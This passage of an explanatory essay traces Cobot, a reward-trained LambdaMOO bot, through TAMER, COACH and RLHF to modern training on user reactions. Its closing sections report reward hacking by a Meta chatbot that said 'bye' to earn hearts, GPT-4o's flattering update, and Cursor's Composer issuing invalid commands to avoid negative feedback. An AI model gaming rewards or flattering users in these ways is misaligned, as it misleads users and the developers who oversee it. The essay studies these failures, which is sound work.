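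If stray rewards are unrelated to the learner's choices, they should roughly cancel out over many events. This reduces the concern for M, who had 594 events, but not for a user with ten, for whom two badly timed hugs could produce a slight learned preference for sports. M and S also seem to have given mostly deliberate feedback. A hug was worth only a fraction of a point, but M's events averaged 1.02 points and S's 1.54, which requires either the explicit verbs or repeated signals for the same action.

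Users also differed in how well they understood what they were doing. Isbell and colleagues list this among the main difficulties, along with users who rewarded inconsistently even when their preferences were stable. Some users would have known that Cobot learned from each person separately and that only its proactive actions mattered. Others had just come in from the Linen Closet and discovered that they could spank the bot. The learning algorithm treated punishments from both groups the same way.

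Users also had trouble seeing that their training had any effect. With nine equally likely actions and one action every three and a half minutes, a particular action, such as an introduction, came up about once every half hour. If a user's reward had raised the probability of introductions from 11% to 15%, the average wait for one would have dropped from 31 minutes to 23, which nobody could notice in an evening. The other people in the room diluted the change further.

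This slow pace, a result of not cluttering everyone's screen, may help explain why so much of the training came from a few people. A user had to give dozens of rewards, with little to show for them, before Cobot visibly responded.

### Limits of the evidence

The experiment had no control period in which Cobot chose among the same nine actions without learning. The months before May cannot serve as one, because Cobot almost never acted unprompted then. The team could have alternated weekly between a learning Cobot and one that picked actions at random. If feedback had declined just as fast for the random version, the decline could not have been due to users' satisfaction with what Cobot had learned.

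The papers also include no measure of satisfaction independent of the rewards. They report no survey of users, and they don't say whether people used the "silence" verb on Cobot more or less often over the months, which would have been a natural sign of irritation. The evidence shows that when M and S were in the room, Cobot did more of what they had rewarded. The experiment didn't address whether they, or the other people there, enjoyed its company more as a result.

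M and S were chosen from the most active trainers rather than at random, and both had strong preferences that Cobot had learned. The papers describe four more users, O, B, C and P, through the features that affected their policies, but give little information about the other dedicated trainers. They therefore don't show how often fifty or a hundred events were enough to teach Cobot something.

The authors acknowledge that nobody could repeat the experiment to find out. LambdaMOO's users were scattered around the world and came and went as they pleased. Even if the same people had taken part in a second run, they would already have known Cobot from the first.

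In the version they submitted in October 2000, Isbell and colleagues called their results "preliminary but compelling" and said Cobot was still collecting rewards. Their 2006 article relied on the same five months of data, but described Cobot as "perhaps the first successful application" of RL in such a complex online social setting. "Successful" is a fair description of the learning for M and S, since Cobot picked up their preferences from live feedback in a crowded room and acted on them. The published results show little or no learning for most of the other 252 users.

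## Cobot's place in the history of learning from human feedback

AI companies now use RLHF to turn language models into chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe in three steps, following InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2022:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the web. They train it on about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people, so that it answers questions.
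2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and annotators say which they prefer. The developers then fit a *reward model* to these choices. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number.
3. The first model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely.

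The annotators never give a score themselves. Developers usually assume that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's output, and they adjust the network until it predicts the actual choices as well as possible. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 88%. Only the difference matters, so annotators need not agree on what a score of 3 means. In the third step, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty:

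E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Shelton also used. It grows as the policy π moves away from the model's starting point. Without it, training tends to drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Cobot's training differed from this on nearly every point:

| | Cobot | RLHF for a chatbot |
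|---|---|---|
| Signal | Points for a single action | A choice between answers to the same prompt |
| Reward model | None; users' points went straight to the learner | A network fitted to annotators' choices |
| Who gives feedback | 254 users, whenever they felt like it | Annotators following guidelines |
| Timing | Live, in public | In batches, before release |
| Actions | Nine | Any text |
| Policies | One per user, mixed according to who was present | One for everybody |
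| Later consequences | Credit could pass back to earlier actions | Each answer usually counts on its own |

The reward model makes the biggest practical difference. Cobot's learner got no signal from the 95% of actions that users ignored. A reward model can score every answer, including those no person has read, and can keep scoring after the annotators have finished. It also scores the text itself, so it could rate a funny roll call above a dull one, which Cobot's learner could not. But its scores reflect what annotators liked when they made their choices, and those scores don't change until someone collects new choices.

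RLHF also lacks Cobot's ability to learn each user's preferences separately. If six annotators in ten like roll calls, a reward model fitted to all their choices will score roll calls highly, and the finished chatbot will favor them with everyone, including people who agree with the other four.

### Work between Cobot and RLHF

Cobot credited each reward to its latest action. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found in 2006 that people do not always intend a reward for what the agent has just done. In their experiment, people trained an agent in a virtual kitchen and could click on an object to give a reward specific to it. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that 15 of 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that the agent was facing but had never handled. They were encouraging what they thought it was about to do. Thomaz and Breazeal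 then let trainers advise the agent on its next action as well as reward it, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that this further improved its performance. Cobot's users could not advise it in this way, for example to ask for a roll call.

The next step came from Peter Stone, one of Cobot's developers, and his student Bradley Knox. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe it as a loop:

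1. The agent adds up the feedback h it has received since its last action.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the feedback its model Ĥ had predicted for that action in that state, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state s and takes the action a with the highest predicted feedback Ĥ(s, a).

If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8 and the next prediction for a similar move will be higher. Unlike Cobot's learner, which added up future rewards, the agent considers only the feedback it expects for the current action. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. For example, someone who punishes a bad move in checkers does so because of where it will lead.

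In Knox and Stone's TAMER, the agent learns nothing from a trainer's silence, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. For Cobot's team, the main problem with silence was that it made success hard to measure. Knox and Stone avoided that problem by testing TAMER on games, where they could judge the agent by its score. The agent didn't use the score in training, but the trainers knew they were supposed to raise it.

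Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while several methods that learned without a trainer had made no progress after a hundred games. Those methods eventually did far better, and the best cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

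For faster tasks, TAMER divides each reward among several recent actions according to how long people take to react. In one experiment, a simulated car acted every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a reward arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. This would not have helped Cobot much, because its actions came minutes apart. TAMER also learned from one attentive trainer at a time, so it did not address the problem of a room full of people who want different things.

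Knox and Stone cite Cobot as evidence that a trainer's feedback is a "moving target". Knox and colleagues explain the idea with a dog that is learning to touch a circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, and then only for touching it higher up. The researchers quote the finding that Cobot received less feedback even as it learned. This is weak evidence that trainers raise their standards, because the decline had several other possible causes. They call the idea a conjecture, though, and they conclude from it that designers should use a learner that can follow changes in the trainer's feedback. That advice would also apply under most of the other explanations.

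COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) builds a similar idea into the algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people's feedback depends on what the agent currently does. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the experiment, they tracked the feedback people gave after watching good, average or bad behavior. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior in that state:

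A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(s, b) Q(s, b)

Suppose a roll call is worth 1 to a user and everything else is worth 0. While Cobot chooses roll calls 22% of the time, a roll call has an advantage of 0.78. Once Cobot chooses them 99% of the time, the advantage is 0.01, so a user who gives feedback in this way will hardly reward them. This fits the explanation that satisfied users stopped giving Cobot feedback. But any other action now has an advantage of −0.99, so the same user should punish Cobot severely on the rare occasions when it does something else, whereas Isbell and colleagues expected satisfied users to leave such actions unpunished. Cobot's logs could have been used to check which prediction was right for M, the user who gave the most feedback.

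MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviors. They report that COACH converges to a local optimum if feedback depends on the policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can still behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

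Isbell returned to the subject in 2013 as a co-author, with Shane Griffith, Thomaz and others, of a method called policy shaping. It addresses inconsistent trainers and arbitrary point values by treating feedback as a label that says an action is right or wrong. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and the action is as likely as not to be right before any feedback. After Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is right is

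C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one approval gives an 80% probability that the action was right, and three give 98%. A hug would count as much as the reward verb, and one mistaken spank would not undo much. However, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the experiments used a simulated trainer instead of people. Real users' mistakes may not be independent, since someone who hugs Cobot to climb its list of playmates will give the same misleading reward many times.

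Two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced preference-based RL in 2011. In this method, people say which of two behaviors they prefer instead of awarding points. This avoids several of Cobot's difficulties. Nobody has to decide how many points a hug is worth, and a user who no longer finds roll calls exciting can still say that she prefers one to a sports headline. But Cobot could not have used the method unchanged, because it couldn't start a roll call and stay silent at the same moment to let people compare the results.

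Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had people compare recorded clips of an agent's behavior, for example in Atari games. They fitted a reward model to these choices while the agent trained on the model's predictions. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Cobot took five months to collect 3,171 reward events.

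### Whether Cobot was a precursor

Cobot was an early example of learning from human feedback. Its training took place in 2000, two years before the two clicker-training systems that Knox and Stone discuss, in which people trained robotic or simulated dogs with rewards.

Whether Cobot was an early example of *RLHF* depends on the definition. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term for any method in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, and they say this includes numerical scores and implicit feedback. Cobot meets that definition. But they limit their survey to methods that learn a reward model, which Cobot did not do, and they trace RLHF "in its modern guise" to preference-based work from 2011. The name came later, in papers from 2021 and 2022.

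Lambert begins his history with TAMER and goes on to COACH and Christiano and colleagues without mentioning Cobot. His chapter is short and concentrates on work that led to ChatGPT, so the omission is hardly a judgment on Cobot's importance. It is more surprising that Stone doesn't mention Cobot in a 2023 interview for Sony AI's *Sights on AI*, because he helped to build it. He says that RLHF is not as new as it seems, calls Knox "arguably one of the first to pioneer in the area", and dates Knox's first paper on it to 2008, eight years after his own work on Cobot.

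The TAMER papers suggest a reason. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that Cobot used human feedback as the reward in a standard RL framework, whereas TAMER built a model of that feedback. 2008 is a reasonable starting date if RLHF requires learning such a model, but it is too late for the wider idea of using human feedback in RL. Stone's interview answer was also given in praise of a former student, so it is weak evidence of how he would write the history.

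Cobot's influence on RLHF seems to have been small. The TAMER papers cite the 2006 article, and Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, Knox's thesis and COACH, so a chain of citations connects Cobot to modern RLHF. But TAMER took from Cobot an observation about how people give feedback, not its algorithm. Neither reward models nor comparisons came from Cobot. The stronger connection may be through Stone and Isbell, who both later developed other ways of learning from people.

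Cobot's method is distantly related to RLHF. Its circumstances, with ordinary users reacting to a program as they pleased, have more in common with what companies began to do once their chatbots had millions of users.

### Training on ordinary users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages. About 0.1% of messages received a heart. At that rate, Cobot's 63,123 actions would have earned about 63 hearts. Meta had enough traffic to build a training set of a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts. The group used this set to fit a reward model that predicted which responses would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot against this model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, that relied on annotators.

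In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline (1,280 per million messages, compared with about 1,000). Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

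This is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Han and colleagues had counted every message without a heart as a zero, so their reward model learned both what people like and when they bother to react. Cobot's developers had the same trouble separating the two when they tried to interpret falling rewards. But Cobot could not have learned to say goodbye to get hugs, because its learner never chose the words.

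OpenAI had a more public failure. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

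Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The users' ratings looked good while the model's behavior got worse. Cobot's team had met the opposite problem, with rewards falling as Cobot learned. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and adds that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

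Live training has also returned. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In one test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3%. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since these could never bring a negative reward. TAMER's rule of learning nothing from missing feedback was safe with a patient trainer and a game of Tetris, but a model that can influence whether it gets feedback can exploit such a rule.

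Researchers disagree about how useful users' reactions are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied remarks such as "Great job!" and requests for corrections in two large collections of chats. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for going along with requests the models should have refused. Using the content of users' complaints to improve answers helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, harder questions.

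Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it had the complaint and in 70% when it didn't. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. The figures for real chats are unreliable because another AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and its agreement with human checks was only slightly better than chance. In a separate test, where the researchers planted the errors, the judge's agreement with human checks was high and feedback still helped.

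Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that applied only to the person making them, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Developers who train one model for all users must discard the rest or risk applying one person's preferences to everyone. Cobot's separate learners could use such feedback, but they would not prevent flattery. A user who rewards agreement would teach her own learner to agree with her, and in a private chat, unlike in the Living Room, no other user's preferences would weaken the effect.
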